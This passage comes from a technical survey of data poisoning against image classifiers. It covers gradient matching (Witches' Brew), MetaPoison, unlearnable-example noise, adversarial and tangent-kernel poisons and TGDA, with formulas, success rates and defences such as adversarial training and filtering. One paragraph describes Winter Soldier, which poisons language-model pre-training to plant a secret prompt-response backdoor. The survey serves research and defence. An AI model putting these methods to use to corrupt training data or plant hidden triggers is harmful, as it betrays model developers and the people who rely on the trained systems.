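Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poison made on one of them, VGG13, succeeded much less often on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides the model and the training procedure. With a 0.5% budget, more than 15% of attacks succeeded over 20 trained models.

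MetaPoison was not tested on the full ImageNet dataset. The closest test used about 2,000 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish, and the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. One poisoned dog photograph was enough for the attack to succeed on all 10 target fish, but this is an easy setting that Koh and Liang had already attacked.

### Witches' Brew: matching one gradient with another

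If an attacker could insert the target image with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the model to misclassify it. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead make correctly labelled images whose training gradient resembles the one the mislabelled target would have produced.

For weights $w$, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the target loss $\ell_t$, which is the loss for the target with the attacker's label. Let $g_p$ be the sum of the loss gradients for the poisoned images:

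$$g_t = \nabla_w \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; w), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; w)$$

$P$ is the number of poisoned images and $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $i$. The attacker trains or downloads one clean network, holds its weights fixed, and minimises the alignment loss

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, w) = 1 - \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training and would be much harder to match.

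To first order, a victim who takes one step with learning rate $\eta$ along the poison's gradient changes the target loss as follows:

$$\ell_t(w - \eta g_p) \approx \ell_t(w) - \eta\, g_t^\top g_p$$

A positive cosine therefore means that training on the poison also trains the victim to mislabel the target. In a real batch, the step also includes a gradient $g_c$ from clean images. The target loss then falls only if $g_t^\top g_p > -g_t^\top g_c$, so the poison must more than offset any increase in the target loss caused by the clean data.

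Differentiating the same expression with respect to the changes $\Delta$ shows how this method relates to the earlier ones. If $B$ is the derivative of $g_p$ with respect to $\Delta$, then

$$\nabla_\Delta\, \ell_t(w - \eta g_p) \approx -\eta\, B^\top g_t$$

The implicit hypergradient was $-B^\top H^{-1} g_t$. Apart from the normalisation by length, gradient matching replaces the inverse Hessian with a single number, which amounts to unrolling one training step. This saves a great deal of computation because the attacker needs no gradients for the clean images, no simulated training and no linear solver.

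A single unrolled step gave poor results in MetaPoison, but gradient matching lets the attacker search over the poison much more thoroughly. Geiping and colleagues used 250 updates, and cutting these to 50 lowered the success rate from 91% to 40%. Matching the gradients by squared distance instead of cosine similarity lowered it from 91% to 61%, although squared distance worked better on very narrow networks.

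### Why alignment may not last

The first-order argument applies to a small step from a particular set of weights. For larger steps, Geiping and colleagues prove that the target loss still falls if

$$\eta L < \frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g\|} \cos\gamma$$

where $g$ is the victim's whole training gradient, $\gamma$ is its angle to $g_t$, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the target loss can change. (The main text of their paper has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof gives this version.) If the condition holds and the cosine also stays above some fixed positive value from some point on, the gradient of the target loss shrinks to zero. This guarantees a stationary point of the target loss, which isn't necessarily a point where the model misclassifies the target.

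The attacker can't guarantee a positive cosine throughout training, because both gradients change with the weights. Suppose the model $y = wx$ has a clean weight of 1, and the attacker adds a poisoned point at (1, 0.4) to move the prediction at $x = 1$ to 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the target's gradient is $w$ and the poison's gradient is $w - 0.4$. At the clean weight both are positive, so the cosine is 1. Once the weight falls below 0.4, the poison's gradient becomes negative, so the cosine is −1 and the poison pushes the weight back up.

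In a deep network, the direction of a gradient can change as well as its sign. A neuron that outputs zero for an image usually contributes nothing to that image's gradient. If the poison and the target activate the same neurons in the surrogate but different ones in the victim, their gradients may hardly overlap there.

Looser limits on the images reduce this problem. With no limit, the attacker could turn a poisoned image into a copy of the target, and the two gradients would match at any weights. With tight limits, whether the alignment lasts has to be tested. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. For the poisoned victim, the average cosine was positive in every epoch. For a clean network, it was positive at first and then became negative, so ordinary training was working against the attacker.

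### Restarts, augmentation and ensembles

The alignment loss has many local minima, so Geiping and colleagues run the search eight times, each time starting from different random changes to the images, and keep the poison with the lowest loss. The poison must also work on networks other than the surrogate.

Victims usually train with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops each image each time it is used in training. The attacker can apply similar random transformations to the poisoned images before computing their gradients. Moving or cropping an image is differentiable if the software interpolates between pixels, so the attacker can backpropagate through it to the original image.

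Geiping and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a limit of 16 per colour value. Each success rate comes from 10 targets with eight victims each:

| Surrogates | Attacker simulates augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% |
| 8 | No | No, according to the table | 78.75% |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

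The entry for eight surrogates is probably a misprint. Geiping and colleagues present the ensemble as an alternative to simulated augmentation, which makes sense only if its victim models were also trained with augmentation. If so, an ensemble recovers most of the attack success lost to augmentation, but simulating augmentation recovers more with a fraction of the compute.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

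In a direct comparison on ResNet-18 with the same budget and limit, Witches' Brew succeeded in 90% of cases and MetaPoison in 42.5%. This comparison somewhat disadvantages MetaPoison, which was tuned for a limit of 8 plus a colour shift. On a smaller network, Witches' Brew succeeded in 86% of cases with a limit of 32, and MetaPoison in 35% with a limit of 16. MetaPoison had the smaller limit because it did worse with the larger one.

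The two attacks differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a MetaPoison attack on CIFAR-10 takes as much as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Witches' Brew processes 500 poisoned images 250 times in each of eight restarts. This totals a million images, as many as in 20 epochs of ordinary training, but each image takes longer because the attacker differentiates a gradient. The attacker also needs one trained network.

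This efficiency made attacks on ImageNet feasible. Geiping and colleagues used publicly available pretrained networks as surrogates and made each set of poison in under four GPU-hours, whereas they estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the data poisoned and a perturbation limit of 8, ResNet-18 victims trained from random weights gave the target the attacker's label in 80% of trials, which covered 10 targets with one victim each.

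The attack takes all its poison from the class that the attacker wants the target classified as, so a small share of the dataset can be a large share of that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% is about half of one class, and a budget of 0.1% would cover nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

Geiping and colleagues also tested Google's AutoML service on a single target, using a poisoned ImageNet with a 0.1% budget and a limit of 32. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all of them.

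The attack weakens quickly as the number of targets grows. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets and a 4% budget, it was 18%. A larger budget did not always help. With four targets, the success rate was 65% with a 4% budget but 46% with a 6% budget. These results fit the argument that a crude approximation is adequate for one prediction but not for many.

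### How much success depends on the test

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks that predate MetaPoison and varied one part of the setup at a time to test whether the published success rates held. Feature collision originally succeeded in 92% of trials, but success fell to 51% when the victim used data augmentation and replaced the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The same changes reduced the success of convex polytope, a related method that surrounds the target with poison in feature space, from 88% to 19%.

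Flipping the target image horizontally cut the success rate of feature collision to 7%, which is a serious weakness if the target is a physical object that a camera might capture from any angle. Success also depended strongly on the pair of classes, and some earlier papers had tested only one or two pairs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates moved in no consistent direction, so a percentage budget alone does not describe the attacker's advantage.

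Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a standard test with random targets and classes, a limit of 8 on the change to each colour value, and victim networks with three different architectures. For networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, the attacker may poison 500 images. Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of these trials, while none of the five other attacks exceeded 3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Witches' Brew succeeded in 32% of trials, but Bullseye Polytope reached 44%. They did not include MetaPoison in the benchmark or Witches' Brew in the tests that varied the setup.

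Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves and got an average success rate of 30%, which is close to 26% given the number of trials. Success varied widely with the victim's architecture. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against another ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and only 8% against VGG11. Using two surrogates of each architecture raised success against VGG11 to 35% and the average to 41%, so an attacker who can guess the likely architectures can recover much of the success lost when the architectures differ. Even that average is less than half of the 90% from their own setup, which allowed pixel changes twice as large and used a victim with the same architecture as the surrogate.

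The choice of target matters just as much. Xu and colleagues ran Witches' Brew against 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight victim models and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

How often clean networks classified an image correctly during training partly predicted how hard it would be to target. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the images that clean networks found easiest and 94% on those they found hardest. The second figure may overstate the attack's effect, because clean networks already misclassify many of these images. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label, the clean network already predicted the attacker's label, which would count as a success without any poison. The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet,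 where some of the targets predicted to be easy were the hardest to poison.

### Defences against gradient matching

The success rates in the original MetaPoison and Witches' Brew papers date from 2020 and are for image classifiers that are small by current standards and were trained without defences. Geiping and colleagues also tested two defences, but neither worked well. One of them, filtering out images with unusual features, removed 248 of 2,000 poisoned images, while random removal would have caught 200.

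The other defence was differentially private training, which limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, had found that it stopped some earlier targeted attacks. Against Witches' Brew, the noise needed to push the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew about the noise could restore some of the attack's strength by adding the same noise while making the poison.

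Later defences have done much better by altering every training image, which avoids having to find the poisoned ones. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a network that rebuilds each image from a fixed set of 512 learned codes, which tends to remove faint changes. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the network reduced gradient matching's success rate to 0% and kept accuracy above 91%. In the same comparison, an older defence, FRIENDS, also reached 0%, and JPEG compression kept the success rate below 2%. A harder test would use an attacker who differentiates through the defence, as Geiping and colleagues did with augmentation.

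Detection has also improved, at least under favourable conditions. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a statistical test that detected Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. The test compares the sets of plausible labels for an image under two versions of the training data. The experiments used 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and a defender with only the poisoned data would find the attack harder to detect.

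### Gradient matching beyond image classification

Researchers still use gradient matching to test new defences, such as *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning training data. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) adapts gradient matching to image search systems that convert pictures into short codes, so that an unaltered query image returns results chosen by the attacker. It matches the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and reports that this makes the attack more successful. Geiping and colleagues had found the opposite for most image classifiers, so the best way to match gradients seems to depend on the model and the loss.

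*Winter Soldier* (2025) extends the idea to the pre-training of language models. The attacker wants the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, but training text that contained the pair would be easy to notice or filter, so the attacker looks for other text whose training gradient resembles that of the pair. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted in small steps, so the attacker optimises a vector of continuous parameters for each position in the text.

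## Perturbing a whole dataset: projected gradient descent and kernel surrogates

MetaPoison and Witches' Brew usually alter at most about 1% of the training images to change a single prediction. In another setting, the attacker can alter nearly every training image and wants the model to fail on test data as a whole. The budget then mainly limits the size of each change, usually to 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, a change people rarely notice.

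This attacker often owns the data. Someone who posts photographs online may want them to look normal to friends but to make any model trained on scraped copies useless. Papers on this setting therefore tend to present the method as data protection and call the altered images unlearnable. All the attacks below use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the changes, but they take the gradients from different models.

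### Error-minimising noise

An example whose loss is already near zero has almost no gradient, so it barely affects training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, use this fact to make images useless to a model. (This is not the Huang who led the work on MetaPoison.) They look for noise that lowers the training loss:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i;\, w),\, y_i\big)$$

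Here $\delta_i$ is the noise added to image $i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is its largest change to any colour value. Huang and colleagues call the search for noise the inner minimisation, and they use PGD to solve it. The victim's training is the outer minimisation in this formula, although it is the inner problem elsewhere in the poisoning literature.

Both minimisations lower the same loss, and the test error that the owner wants to raise does not appear at all. An exact solution could even be useless as poison, because a network that fits the clean images perfectly has almost no loss left for the noise to remove. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the network's training, so that the noise removes most of the loss. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

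1. Train the network for 10 steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take 20 PGD steps on the noise for every image.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

Each PGD step has the form

$$x_i' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_i' - \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad \alpha = \epsilon/10$$

where $x_i'$ is the noisy image and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. Because the step uses only the sign of each slope, every colour value moves by the same amount. Twenty steps can take a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

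With a limit of 8, the noise reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 19.9%. The surrogate was also a ResNet-18, but the noise transferred well to other architectures, reducing accuracy to 18.9% for ResNet-50, 20.3% for DenseNet-121 and 29.0% for VGG-11. Making the noise took about 60% as long as ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues also made a version that adds the same pattern to every image in a class. This version takes about 10% of ordinary training time and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy further, to 16.4%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a limit of 16, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 2.7%.

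### Noise as a shortcut to the label

The idea that the model has nothing left to learn explains only part of the effect. In the same study, even random noise ruined a network if every image in a class had the same noise pattern, although a victim could avoid most of the harm by stopping training at around the 15th epoch. The network learns the pattern instead of the objects because the pattern easily predicts the label, so it does badly on clean test images, which don't contain the pattern.

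Faint noise can be a strong signal because it covers many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8 out of 255 lets each one change by about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear filter with weights of ±1 that match the signs of the noise pattern adds these changes up to about 96. If colour values typically vary by 0.25 and the pattern of signs is random, the image's own content would contribute only about 14.

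Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, tested how easily a linear model can use such noise. They fitted logistic regression to CIFAR-10 images, and its training accuracy was 48% on clean images and 99.98% on images with error-minimising noise. Such high accuracy is also a simple warning sign for the victim, since no linear model should fit natural photographs so well.

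However, poison doesn't have to be linearly separable to work. Autoregressive noise, another type of perturbation, lowered a ResNet-50's test accuracy to 58%, even though logistic regression reached only 49% accuracy on images with this noise.

### A small clean share restores accuracy

The large drops in accuracy require poisoning almost all the training data. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the CIFAR-10 images clean and added noise to the rest, ResNet-18 reached 86.9% accuracy. A network trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.3%, so adding the noisy images helped slightly. These attacks therefore pose a different problem from attacks limited to a few per cent of the data.

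An owner may be satisfied if their own images are useless to the scraper. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird images, the network misclassified most test birds but still recognised the other classes. In a face recognition test, they protected 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The model identified clean photographs of those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

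The protection was weaker against face verification, where a system compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The network learned good facial features from the thousands of unprotected people, and those features also worked fairly well on the protected faces.

### Adversarial examples as poison

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use such images as training data and keep their original labels. They train one network on clean data, fix its weights at $w_c$, and maximise its loss on the altered images:

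$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i;\, w_c),\, y_i\big)$$

This drops the parameters' dependence on the poison. With the weights fixed, the hypergradient of the validation loss would be zero, so Fowl and colleagues use the loss on the poisoned images, which depends directly on the perturbations. The attacker never simulates the victim's training, and the search takes 250 PGD steps.

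In a second version, the attacker chooses which wrong class to target. The attacker pairs each class with a different one, such as dogs with cats, and alters the images to minimise the loss for that wrong label. Each altered dog image then contains faint features that networks associate with cats but still has the label "dog". A network trained on these images learns to associate cat features with the label "dog" and classifies clean images of cats as dogs.

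Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the poisoned images with the surrogate's wrong predictions. A ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.7%, so the altered images contain useful features for the wrong classes. Networks also fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly. A ResNet-18 reached 99.99% training accuracy on them but correctly classified only 6% of the clean originals.

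An accuracy of 6.25% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 10% expected from random guessing. With a limit of 4 instead of 8, accuracy was 40% with the first version of the attack and 24% with the second. The choice of version mattered more on ImageNet, where, with a limit of 8, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6% with the first version and to 1.5% with the second. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the first version pushes images towards too few of the 1,000 classes, and so does not give the victim model features that help tell the labels apart.

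Like error-minimising noise, this poison lost its effect when the victim also had clean data. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was clean, adding the poisoned images raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%. When half was clean, adding them made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues had reported that noise of this kind, made separately for each image, didn't stop a network from learning. They used 20 PGD steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. The number of steps may not fully explain the disagreement, since Fowl and colleagues found that many settings and surrogate networks produced effective poison. They also simulated data augmentation while making the poison.

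### Replacing the network with a kernel

An attacker can also account for the victim's training without simulating it. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replace the network with a model whose predictions at any stage of training have a closed form.

The derivation starts from a linear approximation around the network's random initial weights $w_0$:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top (w - w_0)$$

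The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be curved in the input $x$. A training step on one example also changes the prediction for another, and the size of this change depends on the neural tangent kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top \nabla_w f(x'; w_0)$$

Two inputs have a large kernel value if the same changes to the weights affect both predictions. For ordinary networks the kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. As the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a function that doesn't depend on the initial weights and stays constant throughout training. This function depends on the architecture, but *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) notes that it doesn't depend on the data.

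Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent on squared error. Let $Y$ hold the training labels, $u_t$ the predictions for the training images after $t$ steps, and $K$ the kernel values for every pair of training images. One step changes the predictions by $-\eta K(u_t - Y)$. Averaged over random initial weights, the predictions start at zero, and for small steps they follow

$$u_t = \big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\, Y$$

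If $K_{\text{val}}$ holds the kernel values between validation and training images, the average predictions for the validation images are

$$\hat y_{\text{val}}(t) = K_{\text{val}}\, K^{-1} \big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\, Y$$

The matrix exponential describes how much the model has learned by step $t$. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, training has covered a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta \lambda t}$ of the distance to the labels. Ten steps cover 63% of it when $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 1% when $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001. As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves $K_{\text{val}} K^{-1} Y$, which corresponds to the closed form for linear regression without a penalty.

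Both $K$ and $K_{\text{val}}$ depend on the poison, so automatic differentiation through the formula gives the hypergradient. The attacker computes the validation loss, takes a signed PGD step that raises it, and repeats. Yuan and Wu took 10 steps. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each step was 0.003, so ten steps in the same direction almost reach the limit of 0.031.

The formula also averages over infinitely many random initialisations, so the poison doesn't depend on one seed. MetaPoison needed 24 surrogate networks to approximate this.

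### The cost of the kernel matrix

The kernel matrix has one row and one column for every training image. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it would have 2.5 billion entries and take up 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The work of inverting it grows as the cube of the number of images, and the attacker must also differentiate through the inverse and the exponential.

Yuan and Wu therefore divide the training set into blocks of $b$ images and solve each block separately. This reduces the work from $n^3$ to about $nb^2$, or by a factor of about 156 for blocks of 4,000. The attacker loses the interactions between images in different blocks. These are the test accuracies for different block sizes, using a fully connected surrogate:

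| Images per block | Fully connected victim | ResNet-18 victim | Time listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 49.6% | 91.9% | – |
| 1 | 49.2% | 89.8% | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 37.0% | 80.3% | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.6% | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 20.6% | 39.7% | 34 minutes |

The listed times are probably for a single block, because Yuan and Wu report that the whole CIFAR-10 attack takes five hours with blocks of 4,000 images. Perturbing images together matters, since changing each one on its own did almost nothing. Accuracy was still falling at the largest block size, so treating the whole dataset as a single block might lower it further.

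Fowl and colleagues also optimise each image separately but cause much more damage. This is probably because their fixed network had already learned features shared across the dataset, which gives the separate searches a common direction.

A single PGD step as large as the perturbation limit took about a tenth as long as ten steps. It was somewhat weaker against the fully connected network, which reached 26.4% accuracy instead of 20.6%. Against ResNet-18, the best results with one step and with ten were almost the same.

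### The error for finite networks

The closed form is exact only for an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps on squared error. In a real network, the gradients that define the kernel change during training as the network learns features suited to its data, and the formula does not account for this change.

Yuan and Wu found that the formula's accuracy stayed close to that of a real fully connected network over 10,000 training steps, on both clean and poisoned data. But that network reaches only 49.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the close match is weak evidence of how accurate the formula would be for a modern image classifier. The convolutional surrogate has just two convolutional layers and no pooling, because the kernel for a network with pooling takes much more computation. A similar real network reaches 78.1%.

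Setting $t$ to infinity solves the surrogate's inner problem exactly, but it produced some of the weakest poison. With the fully connected surrogate, a ResNet-18 trained on this poison still reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 36.5% when $t$ was 64. Yuan and Wu explain that poison made for infinite $t$ takes effect only after about a million training steps, and victims stop training long before that. Poison made for a small $t$ contains simpler patterns, which networks tend to learn early.

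Small values of $t$ worked better against convolutional networks, and larger values worked better against most fully connected networks. The best result for each victim therefore slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve without knowing the architecture.

### Accuracy and transfer

These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 and every training image altered:

| Attack | PGD steps | Surrogate | ResNet-18, clean → poisoned | DenseNet-121, clean → poisoned |
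|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise (Huang and colleagues) | 20 per round | ResNet-18 trained alongside the noise | 94.8% → 19.9% | 95.0% → 20.3% |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl and colleagues) | 250 | ResNet-18 trained on clean data | 94.6% → 6.3% | 94.9% → 7.2% |
| Tangent kernel, $t = 8$ (Yuan and Wu) | 10 | Infinitely wide convolutional network | 91.9% → 33.3% | 92.7% → 37.8% |

The kernel attack has the most complete model of the victim's training but does the least damage. Its surrogate resembles the victims less than a trained ResNet-18 does, and the block structure removes much of the coordination. All three attacks transfer across very different architectures. In this setting, an attacker gains more from putting consistent misleading features into the images than from accurately predicting the trained weights.

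The kernel attack was less effective on larger images. Yuan and Wu took 2,600 ImageNet training photographs of two classes, bulbuls (songbirds) and jellyfish, and allowed changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the CIFAR-10 limit. At best, the attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 99.8% to 74.6% (random guessing would give 50%). On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, it cut a fully connected network's accuracy from 96.3% to 1.2%.

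### Adversarial training as a reply

A victim can respond with adversarial training, which minimises the worst loss near each training image instead of the loss at the image itself:

$$\min_w \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\rho_i\|_\infty \le r} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i + \rho_i;\, w),\, y_i\big)$$

If the radius $r$ is at least as large as the attacker's limit $\epsilon$, the maximum covers the original image, because $\rho_i = -\delta_i$ undoes the noise. The victim therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss on the clean training image, without needing to know which noise the attacker used.

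Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83% against the class-targeted attack by Fowl and colleagues and to about 85% against error-minimising noise. When Huang and colleagues tripled the noise limit to 24 but kept the training radius at 8, accuracy was still 79%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a VGG19 network with a radius of only 4, half the usual noise limit. The network reached 83% on the kernel attack's images, 85% on adversarial poison and 72% on error-minimising noise, compared with about 85% on clean images. The guarantee doesn't apply at this radius, so the defence can work far outside the conditions the guarantee requires.

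The main drawbacks are extra computation and lower accuracy. The victim loses about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger drop for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet, from 76% to 48%. A company that needs a highly accurate model may still prefer to find unaltered data.

An owner who expects adversarial training can account for it in the inner problem. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) does this by optimizing noise to keep the loss low even after the victim's worst-case change, which turns the min-min problem into a min-min-max problem. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test, this noise limited the adversarially trained VGG19 to 51% accuracy, while a method that alters a single pixel limited it to 12%. The single-pixel result fits the argument above, because a large change to one pixel lies outside the radius that adversarial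 training covers.

### Data augmentation and image processing

The usual random flips and crops don't remove the noise, but stronger transformations sometimes do. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, raised accuracy on error-minimising noise from 20% to 59%. It barely helped when all images in a class shared a pattern, probably because the pattern survives blending. Against the poison by Fowl and colleagues, accuracy with mixup was only 16%.

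Later work found defences that need less computation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report studies in which JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale weakened many of these attacks, including the kernel attack. In another study, the victim learned the linearly separable part of the kernel attack's noise and removed it from the images, which raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 41% to 82%. Linear separability makes the noise easy for networks to learn, but it also makes the noise easier to remove.

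An owner can anticipate some transformations, as Witches' Brew does with flips and crops. But the owner can't change copies of the images that others have already collected, while the victim can keep trying new methods.

### How the kernel attack compares in 2026

Hapuarachchi and Xiong reviewed the kernel attack after several years of follow-up work and ran their own comparison, training a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images altered by eight methods. Accuracy was 31% with error-minimising noise, 55% with the kernel attack and 77% with adversarial poison.

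The last result contradicts the ranking by Fowl and colleagues, whose poison did the most damage in their own tests. One difference is that their victims started from random weights. A pretrained network already has useful image features, so it may depend less on features in the poison. Earlier comparisons also gave conflicting results on whether the kernel attack or adversarial poison was stronger. The ranking probably depends on the victim's starting weights and architecture.

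The kernel attack is also slow. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a test in which it took 5.2 hours, compared with about half an hour for adversarial poison under the same conditions. They suggest basing the attack on an adversarially trained surrogate to make it more robust, but did not test this.

They also point to victims who train without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to different versions of the same image, so a shortcut from noise to label helps little during that stage. They cite studies in which the kernel attack, error-minimising noise and adversarial poison all failed against contrastive learning.

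## Total gradient ascent and Gradient Canceling: attacks on overall accuracy

Error-minimising noise can ruin a network when it covers every training image, but it has little effect when an attacker can only add a small share of images. When Lu and colleagues added noisy images equal to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, a ResNet-18's test accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.76%. Two other methods reduce accuracy more with the same share of added images. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) approaches the bilevel problem by updating the attacker and the victim in turn. Gradient Canceling starts from weights that already perform badly and searches for poisoned data that would make training stop at those weights.

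### Why a few per cent of poison does so little

Even large numbers of mislabelled images barely harm neural networks. Lu and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with as many mislabelled images as clean ones, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A flexible network can probably fit many wrong labels without changing its predictions elsewhere, whereas a linear classifier has to shift its whole decision boundary to fit them.

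The poison must also outweigh the clean data. Let $g_c$ be the average loss gradient over the clean examples, $g_p$ the average over the poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Without regularisation, training can come to rest at weights $w$ only if

$$g_c(w) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w) = 0$$

With a 3% budget, the poison's average gradient must be 33 times as long as the clean data's and point in exactly the opposite direction. Weights that misclassify many clean images usually have a large clean gradient, so the poison's gradient must be extremely large.

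Experiments on small training sets can hide this difficulty. When Lu and colleagues kept the budget at 3% and varied the number of training images, both the SVM attack by Biggio and colleagues and the back-gradient attack did less damage as the training set grew. Success against a model trained on 100 or 1,000 images may therefore not carry over to a full dataset.

An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly can easily find weights that lower accuracy, but the hard part is getting training to end at such weights. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared direct edits with TGDA's poisoning on a convolutional network for MNIST. Changing the weights directly by 50% of their overall size lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 73.2%. TGDA's poison changed them by 74%, but accuracy was still 98.0%.

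### The total gradient

In the leader–follower game, the victim responds to the poison by training. Instead of retraining the victim fully after every change to the poison, Lu and colleagues alternate between two kinds of update:

$$D_p \leftarrow D_p - \alpha\, B^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \beta\, \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w_t)$$

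The attacker's update raises the validation loss, and the victim's update is an ordinary training step. The total gradient, $-B^\top H^{-1} \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$, has the same form as the implicit hypergradient for logistic regression, but the attacker evaluates it at the current weights, which usually haven't converged. Lu and colleagues compute it with the conjugate gradient method.

This amounts to unrolling infinitely many training steps, whereas MetaPoison unrolls two. Unrolling this far helps only if the curvature at the current weights predicts the rest of training well, and a singular or indefinite Hessian can still give a useless direction.

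The regression example with clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) shows why the victim's weight has to be updated as well. The clean weight of 1 minimizes the clean error, so $\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}$ and the total gradient are both zero there. With a poisoned point at (1, −2), one training step moves the weight to 0.7, and the total gradient becomes 1.7. After 20 steps, the weight is almost exactly 0.5 and the total gradient is 2.5, which is the exact hypergradient.

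The MNIST experiments follow the same pattern. When the attacker's copy of the victim never trained on the poison, the attack lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 0.02 points. One training step per attacker update increased the drop to 1.01 points, and 20 steps increased it to 1.50. Reversing the ratio, with 20 attacker updates per training step, produced a slightly larger drop of 1.71 points but took about ten times as much computation.

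The weights also carry over from one round to the next, so they reflect earlier versions of the poison. Lu and colleagues tried resetting the victim to its clean weights before each update, but this reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 1.11 to 0.80 points.

When the victim instead moved first and the attacker responded, the damage to the convolutional network fell to 0.47 points. A zero-sum variant, in which the attacker maximised the same combined loss that the victim minimised, failed completely against the networks. As in linear regression, hard-to-fit points can raise the combined loss without harming predictions on clean data.

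### A generator for the poison

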